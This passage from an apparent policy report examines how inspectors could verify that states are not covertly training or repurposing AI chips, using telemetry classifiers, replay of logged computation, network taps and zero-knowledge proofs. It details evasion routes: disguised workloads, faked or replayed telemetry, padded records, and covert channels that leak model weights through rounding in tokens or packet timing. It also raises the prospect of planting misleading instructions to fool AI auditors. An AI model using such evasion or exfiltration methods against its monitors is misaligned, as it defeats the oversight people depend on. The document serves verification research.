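The pattern over time is more useful. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update was the easiest part of training to recognise. The update probably spends most of its time moving data to and from memory rather than calculating, so the chip's power draw dips briefly and deeply.

Training also needs more memory, because the chips must store the corrections from the backward pass and the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for the weights alone in inference. The 70-billion-weight model would need about 1,120 gigabytes for training and 140 for inference, before counting intermediate results. Data traffic differs too, because a chip serving customers only needs to communicate with the few others that hold the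 same copy of the model, not with the whole cluster.

But some inference looks a lot like training. When a model reads a long prompt, it processes many tokens at once and keeps the chip busy calculating, as training does. When it writes the answer, one token at a time, the chip spends much more of its time waiting for memory. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the normal range for training. A classifier that relied on this ratio would often raise false alarms.

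### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari instead recorded nine readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the speeds of two internal clocks, and the amounts of data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. Taking readings this often did not measurably slow the chip.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They had disguised 421 of the training runs.

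Their classifier cuts the readings into short windows and calculates 166 statistics for each one, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. It feeds these to 400 decision trees and combines their outputs to determine whether the chip is training. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time with 30-second windows and 98.15% with five-second windows. On chip models missing from its examples, it was at least 99.4% accurate for undisguised work. Accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads when the classifier had no examples of the same disguise.

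The readings contain no weights, training data or customers' messages, so a company might accept this kind of monitoring more readily than an inspection of its code. Rahman and Tajdari also checked some of the readings by plugging one desktop computer into an inexpensive smart plug. During ordinary work, the power at the wall closely tracked the chip's own figures. Some of the disguised runs used an extra 100 watts or more elsewhere in the computer, which the smart plug recorded but the chip's telemetry did not.

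The largest tests used eight chips in a single machine, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands across many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. That seems likely, since the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training on several chips, but nobody has shown it on a full cluster. The tests also left out servers that handle many users at once, which run most inference. They covered only Nvidia chips, so they are little evidence of how well the method would work on Huawei's chips at Horinger or Google's TPUs.

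*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead collects much more detailed measurements. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it uses 24 internal counters and identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a job that normally takes an hour would take 13 to 54 hours. No operator would accept that for continuous monitoring, although an inspector might use it for an occasional check.

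The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because Wave has a different purpose. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes tests of whether a model running inference is larger or smaller than its operator claims. Such tests could expose a company that secretly served customers a smaller model, but not automated research that ran on the same model customers use.

### 99 true alarms and 303 false ones

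An accuracy of 98.2% is too low for an inspector to act on each alarm when covert training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of the training (its recall) but also mistook 3.06% of other work for training (its false-positive rate).

Suppose an inspector monitors 10,000 machines, of which 100 are training covertly:

**true alarms = 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99**

**false alarms = 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303**

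Only about a quarter of the 402 alarms are true, compared with about 97% in Rahman and Tajdari's test. The classifier is the same in both cases, but the shares differ because training was more common in their test, where it made up more than half of the runs.

The problem becomes less serious as a dash gets bigger:

| Machines training covertly, out of 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
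|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 306 | 0% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

A state that moved half its serving machines to training would be hard to miss. Moving even 100 machines would raise the total number of alarms from 306 to 402, so an inspector could notice a change before knowing which machines were responsible. If errors on different machines were unrelated, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 35. But a popular new product that resembled training could raise the total by as much as moving those 100 machines would.

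If the errors were random, repeating the measurement would remove nearly all the false alarms. A second reading of the 402 suspicious machines would leave about 98 true alarms and 9 false ones, and a third would leave about 97 true alarms and probably no false ones. With five-second windows, the three readings would take 15 seconds.

The calculation works only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one reading doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. Suppose 200 of the 303 false alarms come from machines that process long prompts all day and always look like training to the classifier. The second reading would then leave about 203 false alarms, and a hundred more readings would still leave 200. Repeated readings also wouldn't catch successfully disguised training, because the classifier would miss it every time.

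Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found direct evidence of repeated errors when testing two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. The version built with examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which Kimpson hid training alongside inference, but it also labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The version built without such examples labelled only 2.4% of those recordings as training, but it completely missed one of the three runs with hidden training. An inspector who didn't already know the answers could not have told which version to trust.

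The same difficulty affects the power meters outside a data centre. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a persistent background load could keep errors at a real site correlated for weeks, and they suggest calibrating the test on each site's own readings. An inspector could also combine different kinds of measurement, since work that a power classifier mislabels may look ordinary in a record of network traffic. The inspector could instead ask the operator what the suspicious machines were doing, though this takes much longer than 15 seconds.

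### A fast instrument in a slow system

A five-second window is the speed of the instrument. Governments need to know how long the whole system takes, from installation to a decision.

The instruments' readings have to reach the inspectors without the operator getting a chance to alter them. Nine four-byte readings a second from each of 100,000 chips come to about 311 gigabytes a day, which is manageable. Kimpson's more detailed probe took nearly 200,000 samples a second from a single chip, and 100,000 such probes would produce about 3.5 petabytes a day. Inspectors would have to process most of that inside the data centre, on a computer that both sides trusted.

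The operator would have good reason to resist exporting such detailed recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals from computers to work out a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct what users had written.

After the first signal, analysts have to rule out innocent explanations and political leaders have to decide what to do. In the earlier 90-day example, the signal took 30 days to arrive and the margin was 25 days. Getting the signal after one day would raise the margin to 54 days. Getting it after five seconds would add only one more day.

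Good telemetry could shorten the confirmation as well as speed up the signal, because it shows which machines changed and when. In the 14-day example, a faster signal alone was not enough. But if the signal took one day, confirmation took three, and governments had already agreed on a response that took seven, they would finish on day 11, with three days to spare.

All these figures assume that the instruments are already in place. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most verification methods still needed years of research and development. They thought that one design, a secure processor added to existing chips, could be ready and tested in under two years. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) reported in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that neither tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's telemetry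 nor monitoring software that could be shown to be unaltered existed yet. A state that began building such a system after it suspected a dash would be far too late.

### Cloud companies and their tenants

When an AI developer rents chips, the cloud company usually owns the machines and controls the equipment that monitors them, so it already receives much of the telemetry needed to classify workloads. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that governments have these companies observe their largest customers.

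Cloud companies have to know which machines a customer rents and for how long to bill for them, and a customer who can change the software still has little chance of altering the bill. Heim and colleagues learned from interviews with six companies that many also record power use and network traffic to keep their services running well. A customer who rents tens of thousands of closely linked chips for months is probably training a large model. The company can check this against the customer's description of the work and investigate further if the two don't match.

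Classifiers available at the time had reached about 95% accuracy in research settings. Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate might still be too high in practice, because wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator could have serious consequences. They also noted that some leading AI companies run their own data centres, so those companies would be reporting on themselves.

This arrangement could work fairly well inside one country. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on cloud companies, the American government could learn a great deal about both by requiring reports from those suppliers. It could also learn about foreign companies that rent chips from the same suppliers. China would see these reports only if Washington shared them, and would then have to trust that Washington had not edited them. The United States would be in the same position with reports from Chinese cloud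 companies.

### When the operator is the rival

In a state-backed dash, the rival state could control the developer, the cloud company and the people who maintain the chips. Chip telemetry passes through software they run. They could make up the readings, or record real ones during ordinary inference and play them back later. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, a better classifier would not help, because it would still be classifying false data.

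Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a chip would need before their results could apply to such an operator:

- a way to read the telemetry that the operator cannot tamper with
- a secret key in the hardware that signs each reading, with safeguards against replaying old ones
- proof that the monitoring software, including the classifier, is the version that the inspectors approved

Each instrument would have to withstand engineers from a wealthy state who had the chip in their laboratory for as long as they liked. One possible foundation for such instruments is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thought it unclear whether the security assumptions behind such hardware were acceptable for this purpose. Scher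 and Thiergart doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, try to avoid the need for trusted telemetry by looking for signs of activity in timing and memory measurements that are still informative when both the chip and the computer around it may be compromised. These signs can usefully indicate how heavily a chip is being used, but a chip can be equally busy before and after a switch to a dash.

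Inspectors could also bring their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. To disguise the work, an operator would have to change the computation itself, and the four methods Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. But inspectors would have to enter the data centre to install the probes and probably stay there to guard them.

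Kimpson used a similar probe to record only the work that an operator had declared, with no examples of forbidden training, and flagged anything that looked different. In tests on one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

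This approach suits an agreement under which operators declare everything they run, because an alarm means that the work was undeclared, whether or not it was training. It would be harder to use at a busy data centre, because Kimpson tested only one small model and three kinds of declared activity, while a large company runs many models and changes them often. The monitor usually raised constant alarms about a declared activity that was missing from the recordings. If the recordings included some covert training, it could later miss hidden training without any sign that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and periodically test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

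Identifying the kind of work also doesn't reveal how much of it there is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a power meter could at least limit the amount of hidden computation. The energy needed for an operation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. They found that an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of an Nvidia A100's declared capacity without making the total energy use look wrong. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out 116%. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.)

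Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman also works, surveyed the signals that might distinguish one kind of work from another. They assumed that the operator was a state with ample resources, and judged that classifying its chips' activity from measurements such as power use would probably be difficult. They thought it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, because they could then run known tasks on the operator's chips and collect labelled examples. Without this access, inspectors would have to build a classifier on their own chips, and it might not work on the operator's.

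The survey also leaves open the question of stability over time, and Kimpson has since provided some evidence on it. A reference he built from about four minutes of inference on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. References built from several days of recordings did much better, so inspectors would need more than a brief visit.

Control by one state also removes the benefit of combining different measurements. In a commercial cloud, a tenant's declaration and the cloud company's records come from separate organisations, so a contradiction between them can expose a lie. If one state supplies the declaration, the telemetry and the network records, they may agree only because the same people prepared them. A single probe that the inspectors own and guard could therefore be more useful than nine readings from the chip.

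### What a location check would add

American lawmakers are considering a requirement to verify where advanced AI chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would allow verification through building inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. It was still a bill in November 2026, when Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it among three chip-security bills that the Senate might include in its annual defence act.

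The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement chip tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not confirmed this. Foster's account makes the technical objection less convincing, but he said the company never put anything in writing.

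Checking a chip's location by signal means timing how long a message takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Ordinary network delays make the chip seem further away than it is, but never closer.

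Location verification is a way to count chips and enforce export controls. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses it as a way to help regulators find out where chips are. It would not detect a change in use, because if an operator moved every chip in a data centre from customers to a dash, each one would still report the same location. A chip with a well-protected key could in principle sign its telemetry as well as its location, so some of the same hardware might eventually help inspectors monitor use. The American rules would do little, though, about chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

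## Can an operator's account of its computing be checked?

A rival operator could keep a record of everything its chips ran, which an inspector could check instead of guessing from measurements. In *replay*, the inspector re-runs a sample of the recorded computations to see whether they were what the operator declared. In *compute accounting*, the inspector checks that the declared tasks add up to all the computation the site could have done, so that no large block remains unexplained.

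Both need the operator's cooperation, so rivals would have to agree to them in advance. Under such an agreement, replay could expose a large set of false entries within hours. It would help much less with work that the operator never records, or records truthfully and describes as harmless.

### Making the hours add up

Baker and colleagues describe a version of compute accounting based on chip-hours. (One chip running for one hour uses one chip-hour.) The inspector counts the hours for which the chips were active, perhaps with an electricity meter on each server, and then works out how many the declared work should have needed:

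**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per hour × utilisation)**

A hypothetical site has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Running them all for a day uses 2.4 million chip-hours. If the operator declares 2.88 × 10²⁴ operations for that day, the work would take 2 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. That leaves 400,000 chip-hours unexplained, the equivalent of about 16,700 chips running all day.

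Whether an operator's account can be checked depends heavily on the utilisation figure, which can range from below 1% to around 90%. If the inspector assumes 40% but the operator's engineers have secretly reached 50%, the operator can declare enough work to explain every chip-hour, finish it in four fifths of the time, and use the equivalent of 20,000 chips for something else. But if the inspector assumes 50% to be safe, an honest operator that manages only 40% will seem to be hiding a fifth of its computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, which would also save the operators money.

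An operator can also pad the record. It might run a job once and declare it several times, or submit code full of calculations it never performed. Scher and Thiergart point out a similar gap in honest training, where chips often repeat calculations to save memory and so do more operations than the job strictly requires. Inspectors could search for duplicates and ask for intermediate results. Baker and colleagues think useless code would be the hardest of these tricks to catch.

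Power readings are more useful when combined with replay. Kimpson and colleagues found that, with a power meter alone, an operator could in the worst case hide work equal to 116% of declared capacity. That figure fell to 5.9% when the inspector could also re-run the declared work at an observed operating point and the operator accepted all the other restrictions they considered. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would still leave room for 5,900 chips' worth of hidden work, but this is far less than the 50,000 chips the company moved in the earlier example.

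### From a glass fibre to a sealed room

A record is of little use if the operator can rewrite it later. In Baker and colleagues' on-chip approach, the AI chips themselves sign certificates that identify the model, code and data used to produce each result. This would give inspectors the most detailed view of the work, but it depends on security features with a poor track record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Fixing a hardware flaw could require replacing millions of chips. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't easily audit the hardware.

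The off-chip approach leaves the AI chips as they are and adds separate devices to monitor them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a complete design of this kind. The design relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Anyone with the data can recalculate its hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data or find different data with the same hash.

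The checks would work as follows:

1. A network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, sits between a group of servers and everything outside it. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes.
2. The operator stores the original traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic was (the answer to a particular request, for example).
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. By then the operator can't alter the data without producing a mismatch.
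4. The operator sends the original data for those hashes to a sealed room inside the data centre. Computers in the room confirm that the data match the hashes, re-run the computation and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. If everything matches, only a confirmation leaves the room. Otherwise the inspector learns which hashes failed, and an investigation begins.

Two rival states would not trust each other's computers, so the room holds at least three sets of them. The operator trusts one set, the inspector another and a third party a third, and no result leaves the room until the results from all the sets match. Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which they can examine under a microscope.

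The inspector can re-run the work on AI chips it doesn't trust. A small trusted computer gives those chips the inputs but withholds the output the operator claimed, so a rigged chip can't copy the expected answer.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a tap for the link between a whole data centre and the outside world. An operator could hide messages in the timing or labelling of ordinary network packets, so the device also rewrites the labels and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule. They have not yet built the device. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

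Even a working device would leave one large leak. If replay tolerates small rounding differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token a model produces. For a fully used site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that gives:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

A one-terabyte model could leave the site in under three days. The leak matters because a tap at the edge of a site only makes the results of hidden work hard to get out; it doesn't prevent the work. A dash could also produce something much smaller than a model, such as a better algorithm. That might be 300 lines of code, or about 12 kilobytes, and take a few thousandths of a second to send. If exact replay closed this channel, an operator could still signal by faking hardware failures, but at only about 1,000 bits a day, sending the same code would take around three months.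 A state might not need to send anything out, though, if automated researchers could use the results inside the site.

Taps closer to the chips would capture more of the computation. Each tap would carry enough data to fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors could store only samples. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to use such data to confirm that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared.

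### Getting the same answer twice

Replay is most conclusive when it reproduces the original output exactly. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the number of requests a server is processing together, so the same model can give slightly different results for the same prompt. An inspector who sees a small mismatch then can't tell whether it comes from rounding or from an operator disguising what it ran.

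Cankaya's remedy is for the operator to record everything that affects the rounding, including the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions and how the chips divided the work. During inference, only the number of requests in each batch changes from moment to moment, so the operator has just one number to keep logging. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that these details make replay a pass-or-fail test. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. There is some evidence that large developers could do it too, since Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has released software for exactly repeatable computation with apparently little loss of speed.

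To check training, an inspector can re-run the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model partway through. A dishonest operator might join pieces of different training runs, and random sampling could easily miss the few false joins. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computing on every stretch, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. They would also require a random starting point and a random data order to make forgery harder. But reinforcement learning often generates its data during training, so nobody can shuffle it beforehand.

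A check takes less computing when it covers a smaller piece of the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for companies that sell access to secret models. The company hashes the results passed between blocks of a model's layers. The customer then picks a block, and a secure processor recomputes only that one.

### How long a false record could survive

Replaying everything could take a second data centre as large as the original, so inspectors would check a random sample. Let *q* be the chance that they replay any one computation, and *k* the number of illicit computations that the operator has recorded as something else. If replay exposes every false entry it touches, then:

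**chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ**

With *q* at 0.1%, inspectors have a 63% chance of catching an operator who makes 1,000 false entries and a 95% chance after 3,000.

The time this takes depends on how fast the false entries accumulate. In the earlier example of 10,000 machines, if each block in a machine's record covers one minute, then 100 machines doing illicit work add 100 false blocks a minute, or 3,000 in half an hour.

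| Machines doing illicit work, out of 10,000 | Time to a 95% chance of detection, replaying 1 block in 1,000 | The same, replaying 1 block in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 hours | 208 days |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| 5,000 | Under 1 minute | 1 hour |

Replaying one block in 1,000 would need about 10 machines, or 100 if the inspector's software ran ten times slower than the operator's. Replaying one in 100,000 would need only one machine, even at the slower speed.

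Cankaya applies the same formula to the number of checks and the illicit share of the work. After 300 clean checks, an inspector can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the work is illicit, and 3,000 clean checks lower that limit to 0.1%. The number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the site, so replay needs proportionally less computing at the largest data centres.

The times in the table leave out how long the operator takes to fetch the data and how long the computers in the sealed room take to re-run the work. More importantly, they leave out the wait for a challenge. Cankaya's system lets inspectors issue challenges long after the event, and quarterly challenges would be as slow as quarterly visits. With daily challenges, a first signal within a day or two seems realistic.

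The calculation also assumes that the illicit work replaces the declared work. If the operator runs the illicit work in spare time on the same machines, every replay succeeds, and only compute accounting can reveal it.

An honest operator can fail a replay, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. An inspector who checked one block in 1,000 would replay 14,400 blocks a day. If hardware faults spoiled one replay in a million, an honest operator would fail about once every ten weeks. A dash on 5,000 machines would cause about five failed replays a minute, far too many to blame on hardware faults. Small violations are harder to confirm. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how an investigation would proceed and how much more the operator would have to disclose at each stage.

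An operator could also disconnect the taps or refuse a challenge. The inspector would notice almost immediately, and Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a refusal indicates a serious violation, as in nuclear inspections. A state could still begin a dash this way, but it would lose secrecy on the first day.

### True records of forbidden work

If an operator reported truthfully what it ran, every replay would succeed, but someone would still have to decide whether the program was training, customer service or forbidden research.

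Recognising training requires reading the code, which the operator may have written to mislead. No procedure can correctly classify every possible program, so an agreement would have to either restrict the kinds of code operators could run or allow for some mistakes.

Automated research is even harder to check. A request for an AI agent to make a piece of chip software run faster could come from a paying customer or from the developer's own research team, and the model, the computation and even the wording could be the same in both cases. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect.

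He suggests having AI inspectors read the records inside the sealed room. In one early demonstration, a version of Claude examined readings from chips and judged whether they came from training or inference. In another proposal, an AI auditor reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It is not yet known whether an operator could fool such auditors by planting misleading instructions in the text. Inspectors could re-examine old records as their tools improved, which might discourage cheating but would come too late to stop a short rush to get ahead.

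*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes testing whether a data centre's work divides into small, separate pieces, each with a limited input, output and amount of computation. This would avoid the need to judge the work's purpose. Inference divides naturally because one customer's answer doesn't depend on another's. Each step of frontier training starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced, so the work doesn't divide in this way.

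A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 4 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bytes per weight, has to carry 16 terabytes from one training step to the next, 4 million times as much. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their test during a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to evade it. The operator would not have to reveal confidential information.

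This could be a good way to verify a ban on large training runs, but it would miss much of what a dash might involve. Thousands of automated researchers, each working from a few megabytes of text, would pass the test because their work is inference. Reinforcement learning could partly evade the test too. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates a model's attempts at tasks on the 95% of its computing power under inspection, and does the rest of the training on a hidden 5%. The developer would have to keep loading updated weights onto the inspected machines, so requiring inspectors to approve each new version would make this harder.

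### Proof without a sealed room

Zero-knowledge proofs could let an inspector check the record without any of the inspector's devices handling the operator's data. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a stated result, and reveals nothing about the computation's secret inputs. For example, an operator could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model's weights private.

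The proofs take a great deal of computation. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which the chip can do in under half a second at 40% utilisation. The proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long as the work it verifies.

Proofs take too much computing to cover every request, but an operator could prove a sample. One chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 100 chips, or 0.05% of a site with 200,000, can produce nearly 11,000. If none failed that day, an inspector could be 95% confident that false entries made up less than 0.028% of requests. Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would require ten times as many chips for a model 100 times larger, although this extrapolates well beyond the models that zkLLM's developers tested.

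Proofs could also be fast enough to catch a short dash. If half of a site's entries were false, the operator would have a 97% chance of failing at least one of five randomly chosen proofs. Five chips working in parallel would need about 13 minutes to produce those proofs for a model of the size zkLLM handled.

The proofs, however, work with whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the results don't match exactly, and nobody has shown how to reproduce the chips' rounding inside a proof without excessive computation. Most existing systems also require the operator to publish the model's architecture. Proofs of training would be far larger than proofs of single answers, and recent reviews have judged them impractical for frontier models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) dispute that judgement in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Even a proof that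 required little computation would only establish which program ran, and inspectors would still have to decide whether the agreement allowed it.

### What each side gives up

| Method | What the operator exposes | What the inspector can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates signed by AI chips | Little, if the chips are secure | Which model, code and data produced a result | A state could break the chips' security |
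| Taps and replay | Weights, code and customers' messages, inside a sealed room | Whether sampled entries are true | Secrets could leak from the room |
| Compartmentalisation | Little | That no frontier training run is taking place | Automated research passes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Usually the model's architecture | Whether sampled entries are true | Heavy computation and inexact matches |

Replay gives inspectors strong evidence without relying on the operator's chips, but the operator must let a programmable computer built by a rival process its most valuable secrets in a sealed room. Cankaya warns that a leak of only a few bits from the room could matter. The computer could be designed to leak one bit by giving a wrong answer, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults. Even one bit could answer a yes-or-no question about the operator's progress, though a terabyte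 of weights could never escape this way.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same conflict between secrecy and assurance. An American system called CIVET analysed radiation from warheads and showed inspectors only whether an object had passed. Both sides could develop its software together. But according to Cankaya, arms control researchers have not, in three decades, built electronics that both sides trust for anything beyond very simple tasks. His design therefore gives each side its own computers and compares their results.

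Military work may be the hardest to inspect. If governments exempted it, a state could run its dash at an exempt site. If they didn't, they would have to let a rival's equipment into some of their most secret data centres.

### How close the technology is

Estimates of readiness vary partly because some describe the technology that exists now and others what could exist later. IFP judges that none of this technology is mature yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, suggests that adequate verification could be available within a few years. Baker and colleagues, writing in the same month, found a plausible answer to every technical problem they had identified, but expected states to be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers made substantial progress.

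Some of the parts are already on the market. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its trading network. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a "near-term" rating to inference on secure processors that can prove which model produced an answer. Cloud companies already offer suitable hardware. The main AI services haven't built it into their products, but according to the paper, they could do so within two to three years if a regulator required it. Like reports from cloud companies, such proofs would help a government oversee companies at home more than they would reassure a rival.

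Cankaya wants a system that operators could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. These are goals for a system that is still being designed. The draft leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power the sealed room, and where the inspector's equipment would go.

A demonstration on a few servers looks achievable within a year, particularly if AI systems do much of the engineering. A system that both Washington and Beijing would rely on at sites with hundreds of thousands of chips would also need hostile testing, mass production and a negotiated agreement. "A few years" is therefore probably optimistic unless governments start investing heavily soon. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage could be ready much sooner, because they don't depend on complex new technology.

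## What can spies and insiders learn, and how soon?

An engineer with access to a data centre's scheduler can see within a minute that 50,000 chips have stopped serving customers, and which project now has them. A satellite analyst could not learn this, and power readings would be inconclusive. Staff and internal records can also reveal which project the leadership has put first, which researchers have moved to it, and what a new method achieved in tests. Some of this information exists before a dash begins, because managers have to decide on it and engineers have to prepare the clusters. A well-placed source could therefore give a warning before instruments on the chips could detect anything unusual.

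Baker and colleagues expect that the people who know about undeclared work at a known site would include the researchers doing it, the officials who ordered it and the staff who manage the cluster. Anyone who faked the telemetry would know too, so insiders can also expose attempts to fool the technical methods. A large AI project involves hundreds of people. They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many data centre and supplier staff.

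Agencies don't publish how long their sources take to report, so any figure for the delay is a rough estimate.

### A source on the staff

A human source is an employee or official who secretly reports to a foreign agency. Recruiting one can take months or years, so the agency has to do it before the dash begins. Once a source is recruited, most of the delay comes from waiting for a safe way to make contact. If the source meets an intelligence officer every 30 days, news takes an average of 15 days to reach the officer, and a 14-day dash has a 53% chance of falling entirely between two meetings. An emergency signal could cut the wait to a day or two, at greater risk to the source.

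When spying fails, it is usually because the agency has nobody in the right place. A state planning a dash can restrict it to a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that Chinese AI companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because China puts fewer limits on domestic surveillance and its leading companies have close ties to the state. If so, Beijing would probably hear of an American dash sooner than Washington would hear of a Chinese one.

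A good source can also be hard to use. If the agency asks the rival government about a project that only 30 people know of, it endangers the source.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows that a state can hide for years what it does at sites outsiders can see. Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian biotechnology organisation. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*, estimates that Biopreparat had 52 sites and that the system probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height. Some sites were only workshops or garages. Civilian biotechnology never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The buildings and fermenters could have belonged to a vaccine industry, so counting them would not have shown what they were for.

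Western governments were hardly looking for Soviet biological weapons after the United States gave up its own in 1969. Davis recalls that they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. In 1979, anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but American analysts suspected an accident at the facility. The analysts relied mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine the evidence, and he doubted the sources, according to the National Security Archive. The analysts were right, as Russia's president later admitted.

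By 1985 American intelligence had worked out a good deal about the Soviet biological weapons program. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985) describes secret institutes across the country that would keep small "seed" cultures and ship them to civilian factories when needed. Converting those factories to weapons production would probably take "days to weeks". Detecting this is close to the problem of detecting a sudden switch of existing AI chips to a new use, because the equipment would stay where it was while its purpose changed.

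The analysts suspected that the Soviets had tested prototypes as early as 1981, but acknowledged that the evidence did not conclusively link known tests to this programme. They also treated "yellow rain", an alleged toxin attack in Southeast Asia, as established fact, but later evidence has largely undermined that accusation. A policymaker reading the memorandum in 1985 could not easily have told the mistaken judgement from the sound ones.

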